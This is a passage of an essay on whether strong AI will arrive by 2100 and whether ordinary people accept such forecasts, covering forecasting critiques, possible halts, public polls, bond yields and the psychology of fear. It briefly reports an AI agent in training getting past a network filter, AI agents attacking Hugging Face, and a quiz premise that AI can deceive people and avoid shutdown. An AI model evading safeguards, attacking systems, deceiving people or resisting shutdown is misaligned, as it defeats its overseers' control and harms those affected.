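None of the ten numbers looks absurd, but their product is only 0.4%. Critics suspect what Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. As *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) explains, one can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps and giving each a moderate probability. *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* gives the example of the forecaster Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the 2016 Republican nomination. At 50% each, his chance of surviving all six was under 2%. Once Trump had passed four of them, this method gave him a 25% chance, while prediction markets gave him 74%. Each stage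 he survived was evidence that he was a stronger candidate than Silver had thought, so his chances at the next stage should have gone up.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders didn't make that mistake, at least not formally. In the forum discussion of their essay, a critic objected that cheap AGI and a huge expansion of chip production are likely to occur together. One of the two agreed, and replied that they had estimated their 46% for chips and power on the assumption that the earlier conditions hold. Without that assumption, their figure would have been much lower.

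Another critic raised an objection that is harder to answer. He compared their method to estimating the chance that the sum of five normally distributed numbers is above average by requiring each number to be above its own average. The true chance is 1 in 2, but this method gives 1 in 32 because it ignores that a high number can make up for a low one. Similarly, much more efficient algorithms could make AGI cheap without an enormous expansion of chip production. Sanders denied that their framework works this way, and the critic later acknowledged that the essay does consider algorithms far better than the brain. Still, the last five conditions allow for events that slow AI down, while no separate condition covers events that speed it up, such as an arms race.

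The result is also very sensitive to the inputs. Raising just the first five chances to 80%, 80%, 60%, 80% and 70% increases it from 0.4% to 8%. A cautious person who doesn't like to call anything 95% likely can therefore underestimate the result. Ten steps at 95% each give 60%, but at 80% each they give 11%.

*Disjunctive Arguments Can Be a Reverse Multiple Stage Fallacy* points out that optimists can make the opposite mistake. Someone who lists five independent routes to strong AI and gives each a modest-sounding 20% chance of success is implying a 67% chance that at least one succeeds. If she overestimates each route a little, her total can be much too high.

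Even if the 0.4% is right, we can infer little from it about strong AI by 2100. It covers only the years to 2043, and it requires robots and a low price, which strong AI does not. Sanders, who works at OpenAI, considers AGI by 2043 much more likely than transformative AGI. He and Allyn-Feuer also gave transformative AGI a 41% chance by 2100. To get from 0.4% in 2043 to 41% in 2100, the yearly chance must average about 0.9%, more than six times the yearly limit for a 10% total. Sanders says 20 years is very little time to build factories, collect training data and recover from setbacks, and he is much more open-minded about 40 years.

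### War, collapse and deliberate delay

Something might also stop people from building strong AI. The AI Impacts figures for HLMI leave out wars and disasters that would halt research, and it is unclear whether they also leave out a deliberate slowdown.

An interruption would have to be very long to bring the total below 10%. An 80% chance over 74 years is equivalent to about 2.15% a year. If research stops completely for part of that time and then continues with the same yearly chance, the totals are as follows:

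| Length of the halt | Chance of strong AI by the end of 2100 |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| 10 years | 75% |
| 30 years | 62% |
| 50 years | 41% |
| 69 years | 10% |

A war over Taiwan, where most of the world's advanced chips are made, could delay AI by years. But governments would have strong reasons to rebuild the industry elsewhere, and wars have sometimes sped up technology, as the Second World War did with computing. A collapse from which civilisation never recovered would lower the probability more. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at about 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. Together, these risks would lower an 80% forecast by less than three percentage points.

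Regulation and deliberate slowdowns have become more likely than they seemed a few years ago. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, describes how the company paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks that summer and held back its largest planned training run for longer, until 28 August. On 20 September, an agent in training got past a network filter. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then paused other training and testing in which its most capable models could use tools. But OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, so these pauses delayed the company by a few months at most.

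On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the frontier needed pacing. But according to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and OpenAI promised to match that. Later that month, President Trump said the US was "not going to be putting on brakes", the Associated Press reported. Even if governments adopted all of Amodei's proposals and AI progress slowed, strong AI could still arrive well before 2100.

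A ban lasting most of the century is possible. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, and as far as anyone knows, nobody has cloned a person since. Training a leading AI system also takes huge data centres, which are hard to hide. But a ban will get easier to evade as computation gets cheaper. Even if the price halves only every five years, a training run that costs $1 billion now would cost about $1 million in 2076, and better algorithms could make it cheaper still. To keep working, a ban would eventually have to cover computers that a small company could afford, in every country, including those that see a military advantage in breaking it.

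### Slow effects

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy over decades. They are often grouped with people who think strong AI is impossible, but their claim is different. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into useful products, and getting people and organisations to adopt them. Even if invention is quick, the other two steps take time, especially in areas such as medicine where mistakes can kill. They expect people to stay in control, and more and more jobs to consist of supervising AI.

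They also doubt that AGI is a useful milestone, because no single advance in capability would suddenly transform the economy. Acemoglu likewise expects modest economic effects, but Fisher and Severini note that he deliberately looked no more than ten years ahead.

These are good reasons to expect transformative AI later than strong AI, and to distrust forecasts of mass unemployment within a few years. They are much weaker reasons to doubt that strong AI will exist by 2100.

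## Do ordinary people in fact reject the forecasts?

Between two thirds and three quarters of Americans tell pollsters that machines will one day match people at mental work. So most people don't reject the basic forecast when they hear it. But many also agree with statements that seem to contradict it, and few vote, work or save as if they believed it.

### What people say when asked

Yahoo/YouGov (2025) asked 1,770 US adults how likely each of five predictions about AI was to come true "at some point in the future". The survey ran from 23 to 27 October 2025.

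| Prediction | Very likely | Somewhat likely | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will keep improving but never surpass human intelligence | 22% | 39% | 61% |
| AI will be able to do any intellectual task a human can | 22% | 42% | 64% |
| AI will become so advanced that it helps solve problems like cancer and climate change | 15% | 45% | 60% |
| AI will become so advanced that humans can't control it | 25% | 38% | 63% |
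| AI will destroy humanity | 20% | 34% | 53% |

The second prediction is close to strong AI. Only 10% called it "not likely at all".

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) found even more agreement among 2,000 US adults a few weeks earlier. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published the results. Respondents read a description of "expert-level AI", which could do original research, diagnose illness, run a company and learn new skills as well as a skilled human. Seventy-five percent thought someone would develop it and 15% thought something would prevent it. For "superhuman AI", which would far exceed the best people at virtually all mental tasks, the figures were 67% and 23%. Some of those who expected prevention thought governments would step in, so even fewer thought such machines were technically infeasible.

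The description also said that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were working on expert-level AI, which may have made it sound more achievable. But respondents didn't accept everything they read. The description of superhuman AI said that many researchers expect it to follow expert-level AI quickly, perhaps within weeks, and few respondents agreed.

Of the people who scored well on a quiz about what AI can already do, 86% expected expert-level AI, compared with 59% of low scorers. Greater knowledge may not explain the whole gap, because the quiz gave points for saying that AI can already deceive people and take steps to avoid being shut down. A high score therefore partly reflects a readiness to think AI is capable. Among people who described their own knowledge of AI as advanced or expert, only 71% expected expert-level AI.

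Many Americans believe AI is already at least as good at thinking as the average person. In July 2026, 33% of 1,110 adult citizens said it was better, 25% about the same and 29% worse, according to YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump?* They rated its creativity lower, with 25% putting it above people's and 37% below. But some of these answers probably have little to do with AI. In the same poll, 52% rated AI above Donald Trump, and Democrats were much more likely to rate it above Republicans than above other Democrats.

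### Majorities that don't fit together

In the Yahoo/YouGov survey, 61% thought AI would probably never surpass human intelligence, and 64% thought AI would probably be able to do any intellectual task a human can. Since $61 + 64 - 100 = 25$, at least 25% of respondents must have thought both were likely.

Both could come true if AI reached human level and stopped there. That would be strange, since computers already calculate and remember far better than people do, and a machine that matched us at everything else would be ahead overall. It is even harder to see how AI could never surpass human intelligence and also become so intellectually advanced that humans can't control it, but at least 24% called each of them likely.

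The format of the question probably explains part of this. People tend to agree with statements put to them one at a time, and here four very different futures all got between 60% and 64%. The published answers to this question include no "not sure" option, although 17% chose "not sure" when the same survey asked how AI would affect their own lives. "Somewhat likely" is also vague, and someone who uses it to mean a 40% chance can consistently apply it to two predictions that can't both come true.

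In the 1950s, the political scientist Philip Converse studied interviews in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions every two years. Many switched sides and then switched back, apparently at random, and he concluded that they had no real opinion and had made up an answer for the interviewer. If many answers about AI are like this, neither the 61% nor the 64% is good evidence of whether the public accepts or rejects strong AI. The small groups who answered "very likely" or "not likely at all" are probably a better guide to firm opinion.

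The share of Americans who expect AI to destroy humanity also ranges from 17% to 53%, depending on the poll and which answers one counts. In the Yahoo/YouGov poll, 53% of respondents thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, in a poll run for the magazine The Argument between 29 May and 3 June 2026. In a September poll for Politico, taken after several well-publicised warnings, 17% said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, according to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026).

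### Worry

Polls about worry agree more closely. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 38% of Americans were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Cumhuriyet's *Ankete göre ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığı tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor* gives the sample size as 1,202. Two weeks earlier, YouGov had interviewed 2,051 adults for CBS. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most of them worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, though they wanted to slow AI down rather than stop it.

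An October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported that 63% held that view in February. In a YouGov (2026) poll from late May and early June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly.

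These answers are weaker evidence of belief in strong AI than they seem. People can worry about things they think unlikely, and Quinnipiac asked only whether AI "could potentially" threaten survival. Much of the worry also doesn't require strong AI. When Quinnipiac asked respondents which concerned them more, 52% chose people using AI to do harm, and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. Still, the worry is evidence against the idea that the public thinks AI is all hype, because people who thought that would be unlikely to see it as a threat to survival.

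### Are the public's dates later than the experts'?

In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked all three groups on its panel when an AI system would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median answers were 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public.

The three groups nearly agreed about the near future. When the survey began, the longest task that any system could complete at that success rate was about 1.5 hours. The public expected 3 hours by the end of 2026, the experts 3.4 and the superforecasters 3.5. (A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours 6 minutes before the survey had even closed.)

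An increase from 3 hours to 8 is about 1.4 doublings. If that takes from the end of 2026 until the middle of 2037, the time horizon doubles only about once every seven years, although the public had just forecast a doubling in eight months. The experts' medians imply a doubling about every three years. A group's medians needn't match any one person's view, and hardly anyone will have done this calculation. But the public's answers imply that AI will improve quickly until the end of 2026 and then slow sharply, while the experts' answers imply a milder slowdown.

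The public also expects AI to have less impact than experts do. On Nate Silver's scale of technological impact, credit cards are at level 7 and electricity is at level 8. The public's average forecast for AI in 2040 was 7.25, closer to credit cards, while the experts' average was 8.06, slightly above electricity.

Other surveys have found the public giving surprisingly early dates for advanced AI. For *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 US adults in 2018. The median respondent gave a 54% chance that by 2028 machines would do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. In 2016, AI researchers had given an even chance of HLMI by 2061. HLMI is a harder test, but that seems unlikely to explain a 33-year gap. In the Sentience Institute's 2023 AIMS survey, the median forecast was that AI would become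 sentient within five years.

Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) make a fairer comparison in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* because they asked both groups the same questions. In May 2024, they surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults about when AI would have subjective experience, the ability to feel and perceive things from its own point of view. The median date for a 50% chance was 2050 in both groups. The public's date for a 90% chance was earlier (2075, against 2100), but the public also gave a 25% chance that it would never happen, compared with 10% among researchers. Overall, the two groups' timelines didn't differ significantly.

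Many people connect strong AI with subjective experience, although the two are different. Most of the public respondents thought AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write a complex book. Anyone who believes this should consider strong AI no more likely than AI with subjective experience. Most of the researchers thought a machine could do such work without subjective experience.

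Differences in the questions may explain why the public's dates are early in some surveys and late in others. "Human-level AI" may sound close to someone who thinks ChatGPT is already cleverer than most people she knows. If she is asked when AI will complete a full day's programming with an 80% success rate, she has to think about a task AI might fail at, and may give a later date. Whatever the reason, ordinary people don't always expect AI progress to be slower than experts do. Their median dates also mostly fall within their own lifetimes. A 30-year-old today will be 41 in 2037 and 54 in 2050.

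### Votes and jobs

Jain's poll suggests that people who expect a catastrophe from AI hardly care more than others about AI policy, although one would expect them to if they acted on that belief. Only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. Human extinction from AI seemed likely to 27%, and 25% of voters both thought this and left AI out of their top two. About 2% therefore thought extinction likely and gave AI priority. That is roughly one in fourteen of those expecting extinction, compared with about one in eighteen of everyone else. The numbers are so small that rounding could account for the difference.

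These voters may put the cost of living and healthcare first and still care about AI, so the poll's headline that they "don't care" goes too far. The 6% may also be out of date, because the poll came before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July and before the September warnings.

People do act politically on AI when it affects their neighbourhood. Birnbaum (2026) reports in *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them* that 65% of Americans oppose building an AI data centre in their community. But their main reasons are electricity costs, water use and noise, which would bother them even if AI never improved.

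The same poll found a similar gap between what people expect for jobs in general and what they fear for their own. Quinnipiac surveyed 1,397 adults by phone in March 2026, and 70% expected AI to reduce the number of job opportunities, while 7% expected it to increase them. A year earlier, 56% had expected a reduction (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). Only 30% feared that AI would make their own jobs obsolete, up from 21%, according to Government Technology's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?* (2026).

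These answers can both be right. If AI eliminates one job in ten, there will be fewer jobs, but most workers will keep theirs. The answers are harder to reconcile for someone who expects AI to do any intellectual task a human can, unless she works with her hands or will retire first. Yahoo/YouGov found a similar gap, with 47% expecting AI to have a mostly negative effect on humanity but only 32% expecting a mostly negative effect on their own lives.

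It is hard to know whether people are changing careers because of AI. In a Computing Research Association survey in autumn 2025, 62% of the university computing departments that responded reported falling undergraduate enrolment. Some students may have been avoiding work they expected AI to take over, but a weak job market for new programmers would have had the same effect. Older workers have fewer options. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he could picture driverless trucks running up and down his motorway day and night, and that there was nothing he could do to control it.

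### What savers seem to expect

Household savings are hard to interpret because savers might react to strong AI in opposite ways. In *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish look at interest rates instead. They argue that rates should rise whether savers expect transformative AI to kill them or to make them rich, because in both cases people have less reason to lend, so borrowers have to offer more.

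A standard formula in economics expresses this as

$$r = \rho + \delta + \gamma g.$$

Here $r$ is the interest rate after inflation, $\rho$ measures people's impatience, $\delta$ is the yearly chance of extinction, $g$ is the growth of consumption, and $\gamma$ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. If $\rho = 1\%$, $\gamma = 1$ and there is no risk of extinction, the interest rate is 3% when growth is 2%, and 11% when growth is 10%.

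If everyone knew that AI would raise growth from 2% to 10% in 19 years' time, a 30-year bond would have to pay about 5.9% a year. If savers gave this only even odds, the yield would be much lower, at about 4.1%. They would pay just under 30 cents today for a promise of $1 in 30 years, the average of the 41 cents it is worth if growth stays slow and the 18 cents it is worth if growth speeds up. If AI raised growth to 30%, as in the more dramatic forecasts, the yield at even odds would be about 5.2%.

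The institute's experts give AGI a roughly even chance of arriving within the next 30 years, so investors who shared their view and expected explosive economic growth to follow should be demanding high interest rates. In January 2023, when Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first published this argument, investors were not doing so. Thirty-year inflation-protected US government bonds paid about 1.5%. By 2025 they paid about 2.5%, but heavy government borrowing could explain the rise, and similar bonds paid almost as much in the mid-2000s.

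There are several objections to inferring so much from interest rates. A worker who expects a machine to replace her might save more to own shares in the machines before her wages disappear, and this would push rates down. Investors who do expect transformative AI may also be too few to move the market. They could bet against long-term bonds, but they might lose money for years before other investors agreed with them. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish can point to evidence from many countries that long-term rates do rise when people expect faster growth, though people in those countries were not expecting growth of 30%.

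*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, reports that long-term US bond yields typically fell around the release of major AI models in 2023 and 2024, and stayed lower for weeks. On the standard theory, investors had become less hopeful about growth, or thought that extreme outcomes such as extinction or enormous wealth had become less likely. Alternatively, the theory may leave out something important about how people save.

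Interest rates are therefore decent evidence that investors as a whole aren't confident of explosive growth within 30 years. They are weaker evidence about strong AI, which could arrive without producing such growth. And they provide little evidence of what ordinary people think, since pension funds, banks and governments hold most of these bonds.

Birnbaum reports that Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft nevertheless planned to spend a combined $650 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. This spending could pay off if AI becomes very useful but falls short of strong AI, so it doesn't prove that the companies expect strong AI. But they are at least acting on a forecast of rapid progress.

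### Which kind of acceptance is missing

Only about one in ten Americans rejects outright the idea that machines may match people. Most have at least heard of it and agree when a pollster suggests it, and many give dates they could live to see. But both the agreement and the dates depend so much on the wording of the question that few people can have thought about them for long. Of the four ways to take a forecast seriously, acting on it is the most clearly missing, even among people who say they expect the worst.

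The other nine may be sincere even though they haven't acted on the forecast. Theusch may believe what he told the reporter and still have no better plan than to keep driving until he retires. But a 20-year-old choosing a profession or a government planning its pensions for 2060 has more to gain from taking the forecast seriously.

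## How can fear keep people from accepting a forecast?

People who campaign against advanced AI often say that the public ignores forecasts about it because they are frightening. Psychologists have good evidence that fear makes some people avoid bad news, but much weaker evidence that it makes people disbelieve a warning they have already heard. In some experiments, fear makes a danger seem bigger. Nearly all of this research is about illness, money or terrorism, so we can only infer that it applies to AI.

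### What the campaigners claim

According to PauseAI's *The difficult psychology of existential risk*, most people first respond to the idea that AI could wipe out humanity with ridicule, denial and disbelief. The group, which wants a pause in AI development, thinks accepting the danger is so unpleasant that people look for a more comforting explanation of the warnings. They may decide that the people giving the warnings belong to a cult, or that AI companies are exaggerating to attract investors.

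Someone can expect strong AI without expecting it to cause human extinction. But for people who fear that it will, one way to get rid of the fear is to deny that strong AI will ever exist. A forecast of mass unemployment could also lead people to reject strong AI out of fear.

PauseAI's own account suggests that fear isn't the whole explanation. PauseAI says the fear often comes only after people have thought about the subject for a long time, and that AI triggers none of our instinctive fears, as heights and snakes do. If people laugh first and become afraid months later, fear can't explain why they laughed. They may feel faintly uneasy at the start and dismiss the idea before the feeling grows, but PauseAI offers no measurements to show this.

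In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, the pseudonymous A. Nobody treats human extinction from AI as inevitable and says that people who disagree are "rejecting the emotional consequences of the logic". A. Nobody even lists "There are too many unknowns" as a psychological defence. But forecasters disagree by decades about when strong AI will arrive, so that objection is reasonable whatever the person making it feels. If every objection is treated as a sign of fear, no objection can count against the argument. A. Nobody also complains that friends said little more than that they had read the essay. They may have been frightened, or unconvinced and polite.

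### Avoiding the news

Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein (2017), in *Information Avoidance*, review many cases in which people turn down free information that could help them. They call avoidance "active" only if a person knows the information exists and would decline it even if getting it took no money, time or effort. Someone who skips a long report on AI because she is busy isn't actively avoiding it.

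One study offered people tests for two herpes viruses. Of the participants, 5% gave up $10 to avoid learning their result for type 1, and 16% did so for type 2, which most participants considered more serious. Another study surveyed more than 2,200 people at high risk of HIV. Of those who had taken a test, 18% never went back for the result, and 23% of these, or about 4% of everyone tested, said they had been afraid to.

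People can also avoid a message while it is playing. In 1967, the psychologists Brock and Balloun played speeches about smoking and cancer through static, which listeners could clear by pressing a button. Smokers were keener to clear the static from a speech that denied the link with cancer, while non-smokers were keener to clear it from one that supported the link. Fear may not be the reason, because people who prayed often were also less keen to clear the static from a speech attacking Christianity. Perhaps listeners just like to hear that they are right.

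Investors provide the largest body of evidence. Karlsson, Loewenstein and Seppi (2009), in *The ostrich effect*, imagine an investor who hears how the market has done and expects a return of $p$ on her own shares. She can look up the exact figure today or wait until she learns it anyway. Looking makes the news hit harder, by a fraction $\alpha$, but she then gets used to it. If she doesn't look, a fraction $\theta$ of the feeling is still to come when she finds out. In the simplest version of the model, her feelings are proportional to her gains and losses, and the advantage of looking today is

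$$(1+\alpha)p - (p + \theta p) = (\alpha - \theta)p.$$

If $\alpha$ is larger than $\theta$, looking makes her feel better when $p$ is positive and worse when $p$ is negative. She therefore checks after good news and delays checking after bad news, even though she will eventually learn the result.

Karlsson and colleagues found that Scandinavian and American investors checked their portfolios more often in rising markets than in flat or falling ones. Sicherman, Loewenstein and colleagues later found in *Financial Attention* (2016) that logins fell by 9.5% after market declines. *Financial Attention* also reports that investors logged in much more often than they traded, so many were probably checking for pleasure. According to Carnegie Mellon University, those with larger balances were more selective about when they checked. But a 9.5% fall leaves more than nine in ten logins, so investors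 still looked most of the time.

People may avoid news about a danger even though they believe it is real. An investor who doesn't log in to her account suspects that she has lost money, and a patient who doesn't collect his HIV result may be almost sure that it is positive. This research could therefore explain why someone who suspects that AI will take her job doesn't read about it, but not why someone who has never worried about AI finds the forecast absurd. Also, no amount of reading will settle when strong AI will arrive, whereas a blood test usually settles whether a person has a virus.

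A researcher could adapt the herpes study to AI by offering workers a free estimate of when machines will be able to do their jobs and counting how many give up $10 to avoid seeing it. Some who refused might be choosing sensibly. Golman and colleagues point out that people at risk of a genetic disease can live happily for years without knowing whether they have it. A bookkeeper one year from retirement loses little by ignoring the estimate, though a student choosing a profession could lose a lot.

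### A danger with no remedy

The communication researcher Kim Witte has a theory of when fear leads to denial, which she first published in 1992 in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals*. As Witte (1995), in *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, explains, a person who hears a warning goes through these steps:

1. She judges how bad the threat is and how likely it is to affect her. If it seems trivial or irrelevant, she pays no more attention.
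2. If it seems serious, she becomes afraid and considers efficacy: whether anything can be done about the threat, and whether she can do it herself.
3. As long as efficacy seems to outweigh the threat, she tries to control the danger. Someone worried about skin cancer buys sunscreen.
4. Once the threat seems to outweigh efficacy, she tries to control her fear instead. She may refuse to think about the threat, deny it, or decide that the warning is an attempt to manipulate her.

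Under Witte's theory, people seem likely to deny the danger of strong AI, since a truck driver or a nurse can do very little about what AI companies build. Yet Ron Theusch, the truck driver who felt powerless to stop driverless trucks, had no trouble imagining them. The voters in Jain's poll who expected extinction but didn't make AI a priority weren't denying the danger either. They may have been trying not to think about it, which would also fit the theory.

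The theory is hard to test by observing behavior alone because it explains inaction in two opposite ways. In 1988, US health and environmental officials said that about 80 million households should test their homes for radon, a radioactive gas that causes lung cancer. Testing was cheap and the problem was fairly easy to fix, but few people responded. Witte thinks they didn't see radon as a threat. Someone who ignores a forecast about AI may likewise see no threat, or may find the threat too frightening to think about.

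Witte also counts angry protests by people living near a nuclear reactor as controlling fear. But the protesters may be trying to get the reactor closed, which would be controlling the danger. If denial, silence and protest all fit the theory, it is hard to think of a response to fear that would contradict it.

Experiments with frightening messages are a better test. If people respond with denial when they are afraid and feel unable to act, messages that frighten them without telling them what to do should backfire. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples, with 27,372 people, and compared those who saw a more frightening message with those who saw a milder one or none. The frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the recommended direction by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. If the results follow a bell curve, the average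 person who saw the frightening message was closer to the recommendation than about 61% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if the message had no effect.

Messages had an average effect of 0.43 when they assured people that the advice would work or that they could follow it, and 0.21 when they didn't. Witte was right that efficacy helps, but leaving it out usually weakened a message without making it backfire. There were exceptions. In Smalec and Klingle's experiment on bulimia, a low-efficacy message had an effect of −0.60 and a high-efficacy one 1.40, but each figure comes from only 22 people. Wong and Cappella tested anti-smoking messages on far more people and found no effect with low efficacy and an effect of 0.81 with high efficacy.

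Very frightening messages seemed to work about as well as moderately frightening ones. In the 21 samples that allowed a fair comparison, they did 0.05 standard deviations worse. The confidence interval ran from 0.34 worse to 0.24 better, so a moderate effect in either direction is possible.

These results are good evidence that frightening people does not generally drive them into denial. They are less informative about forecasts of strong AI, because most of the messages concerned health and the experiments measured attitudes, intentions and behaviour, not the probability people gave to an event. Only 71 of the samples measured how afraid people were.

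Witte says that when a message gives no advice, people fall back on what they already believe. A smoker, for example, knows he could quit even if a warning poster doesn't mention it. Someone who learns that machines may outdo people at nearly all mental work may have no such remedy. The average of 0.21 could therefore be too optimistic a guide to how she would respond.

### Learning more from good news than from bad

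Fear might also weaken the effect of bad news on people who do listen to it. In *How unrealistic optimism is maintained in the face of reality* (2011), Sharot, Korn and Dolan asked 19 people to estimate their chances of suffering each of 80 misfortunes, such as robbery and Alzheimer's disease. After each estimate, the participants saw how likely the misfortune was for an average person in their circumstances. Later they estimated all 80 again.

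In the paper's illustration, the average risk of cancer is 30%. Someone who had estimated her own risk at 40% lowers it to 31%, but someone who had estimated 10% raises hers only to 14%. Fifteen of the 19 participants revised their estimates more for good news than for bad. For each extra ten points between a participant's estimate and the average, revisions were about seven points larger when the news was good and about three points larger when it was bad. Participants remembered good and bad figures equally well, so forgetting doesn't explain the difference.

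If people treated forecasts about AI the way they treated forecasts in the study by Sharot and colleagues, someone who dreaded strong AI and gave it a 20% chance would move to about 40% on hearing that experts say 80%. Someone who looked forward to it would move to about 63%. The difference is large, but even the person who dreaded strong AI would move toward the experts' estimate. The study asked only about personal misfortunes, and people may treat a forecast about the whole world differently.

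Shah, Harris and colleagues (2016), in *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating*, argue that Sharot and colleagues' method can show a bias where there is none. In that method, news counts as bad whenever the average risk is higher than a participant's estimate of their own risk. But whether the news is really bad depends on what the participant had thought the average was.

A non-smoker might think that the average risk of some disease is 40% and that his own odds are half the average, which puts his own risk at 25%. He then learns that the average is only 30%, which is good news. Halving the odds again gives him a risk of about 18%, so he is right to lower his estimate. But because 30% is higher than his original 25%, the experiment counts the new figure as bad news and his lower estimate as a change in the wrong direction.

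The reverse mistake can happen with people who know they are at high risk. But when a misfortune is uncommon, a few people at high risk often raise the average, so most people are below it. The mistakes then don't cancel out, and a group of rational people can look too optimistic.

By the same reasoning, people should look too pessimistic about rare good events, whereas a real optimism bias would make them look too optimistic. Discover's *The Myth of the Optimism Bias?* calls this pessimism the criticism's crucial prediction and reports that Shah and colleagues found it in a series of experiments.

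Defenders of the original finding disagree. *Optimistic update bias holds firm* (2017) reanalyses the experiments by Shah and colleagues and finds optimism about good events after correcting for confounds. It also argues that the simulated people in their paper don't behave like the real participants. Another analysis, *A descriptive Bayesian account of optimism in belief revision*, questions much of the evidence for optimism but finds that people generally change their minds less than the evidence warrants. Such caution would make people slower to accept any surprising forecast, frightening or not. Because the dispute is unresolved, unequal updating is weak evidence that people reject forecasts about AI out of fear.

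### Fear of death

PauseAI also suggests that people deny the danger because they can't face their own deaths. The best-known version of this idea is terror management theory, which the psychologists Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon developed in the 1980s. It holds that people control their fear of death by clinging to beliefs that make their lives seem meaningful, and by feeling that they live up to those beliefs. A forecast that machines might replace or kill us could remind people of death and threaten their belief that humans are special. If the theory is right, they should then defend that belief more strongly.

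In a 1994 experiment, Greenberg and colleagues asked some American students to write about their own deaths and others to write about watching television. The students then read one essay praising the United States and another criticising it. Those who had written about death more strongly preferred the author who praised their country.

Other researchers have had trouble repeating this. In Many Labs 4, a project that Richard Klein and colleagues published in 2022, 17 laboratories repeated the experiment with 1,550 people and found no effect. Some of the laboratories followed advice from the original researchers, but this made no difference. Supporters of terror management theory objected that some laboratories had tested too few people. The result undermines one of the theory's standard demonstrations, though it doesn't refute every claim in the theory.

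Tannenbaum and colleagues tested three of the theory's predictions and found support for none. One was that mentioning death should make a message less effective if it asks people to give up something that supports their self-esteem, such as tanning. For such messages, the average effect was −0.11 when they mentioned death and 0.48 when they didn't. The difference is in the predicted direction, but the 0.48 came from only six samples, and the confidence intervals overlapped.

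### When fear makes a danger seem bigger

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that fear often leads people to worry too much. He attributes this to "probability neglect," in which people who feel strong emotion about an outcome focus on how bad it would be and give little thought to how likely it is. One of his main examples is a 2001 study in which Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked students how much they would pay to avoid either losing $20 or getting a painful electric shock.

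| Outcome to avoid | Median payment at a 1% chance | Median payment at a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Painful electric shock | $7 | $10 |

When the chance was 99 times as high, the students would pay 18 times as much to avoid losing the money but only 1.4 times as much to avoid the shock.

Frightening details can also make people value protection inconsistently. In a 1993 study, Eric Johnson and colleagues asked people how much they would pay for life insurance on a single flight. On average, people offered $14.12 for cover against death from terrorism and $12.03 for cover against death from any cause, which includes terrorism.

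In an experiment with 973 Americans a few weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Jennifer Lerner and colleagues prompted some participants to dwell on what made them afraid about the attacks, and others on what made them angry. The frightened participants gave higher estimates of future risks than the angry ones. Fear may have raised the estimates or anger may have lowered them, but the result doesn't fit well with the idea that fear mainly produces denial.

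Witte also describes supporting research by the psychologist Paul Slovic. Ordinary people can find a risk unacceptable even when experts put it at one in a million. They react most strongly to dangers that seem catastrophic and beyond their control, and they also care about whether a danger is new and poorly understood. Nuclear accidents and DNA technology had all these features when Slovic studied them, and strong AI seems to have them now. Witte expects people to cope with such dangers partly through denial, while Slovic's findings suggest the public will often worry more than the experts.

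The polls on AI fit the second expectation somewhat better. More than a quarter of the voters in Jain's poll called extinction likely. If they meant a chance of more than half, they were far more pessimistic than the median researcher in the AI Impacts survey, who gave it a 5% chance. Some people may have responded to fear with denial, but a poll that asks each person only once can't show how many.

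Probability neglect also helps explain why we can learn so little about people's beliefs from polls about worry. Someone who is terrified of extinction may feel much the same whether she thinks the chance is 5% or 50%, so we can't infer from her fear which figure she accepts. Fear may distort the judgement of people who expect strong AI as well as people who dismiss it. PauseAI's page, for example, describes its author's stress and anxiety while writing it.

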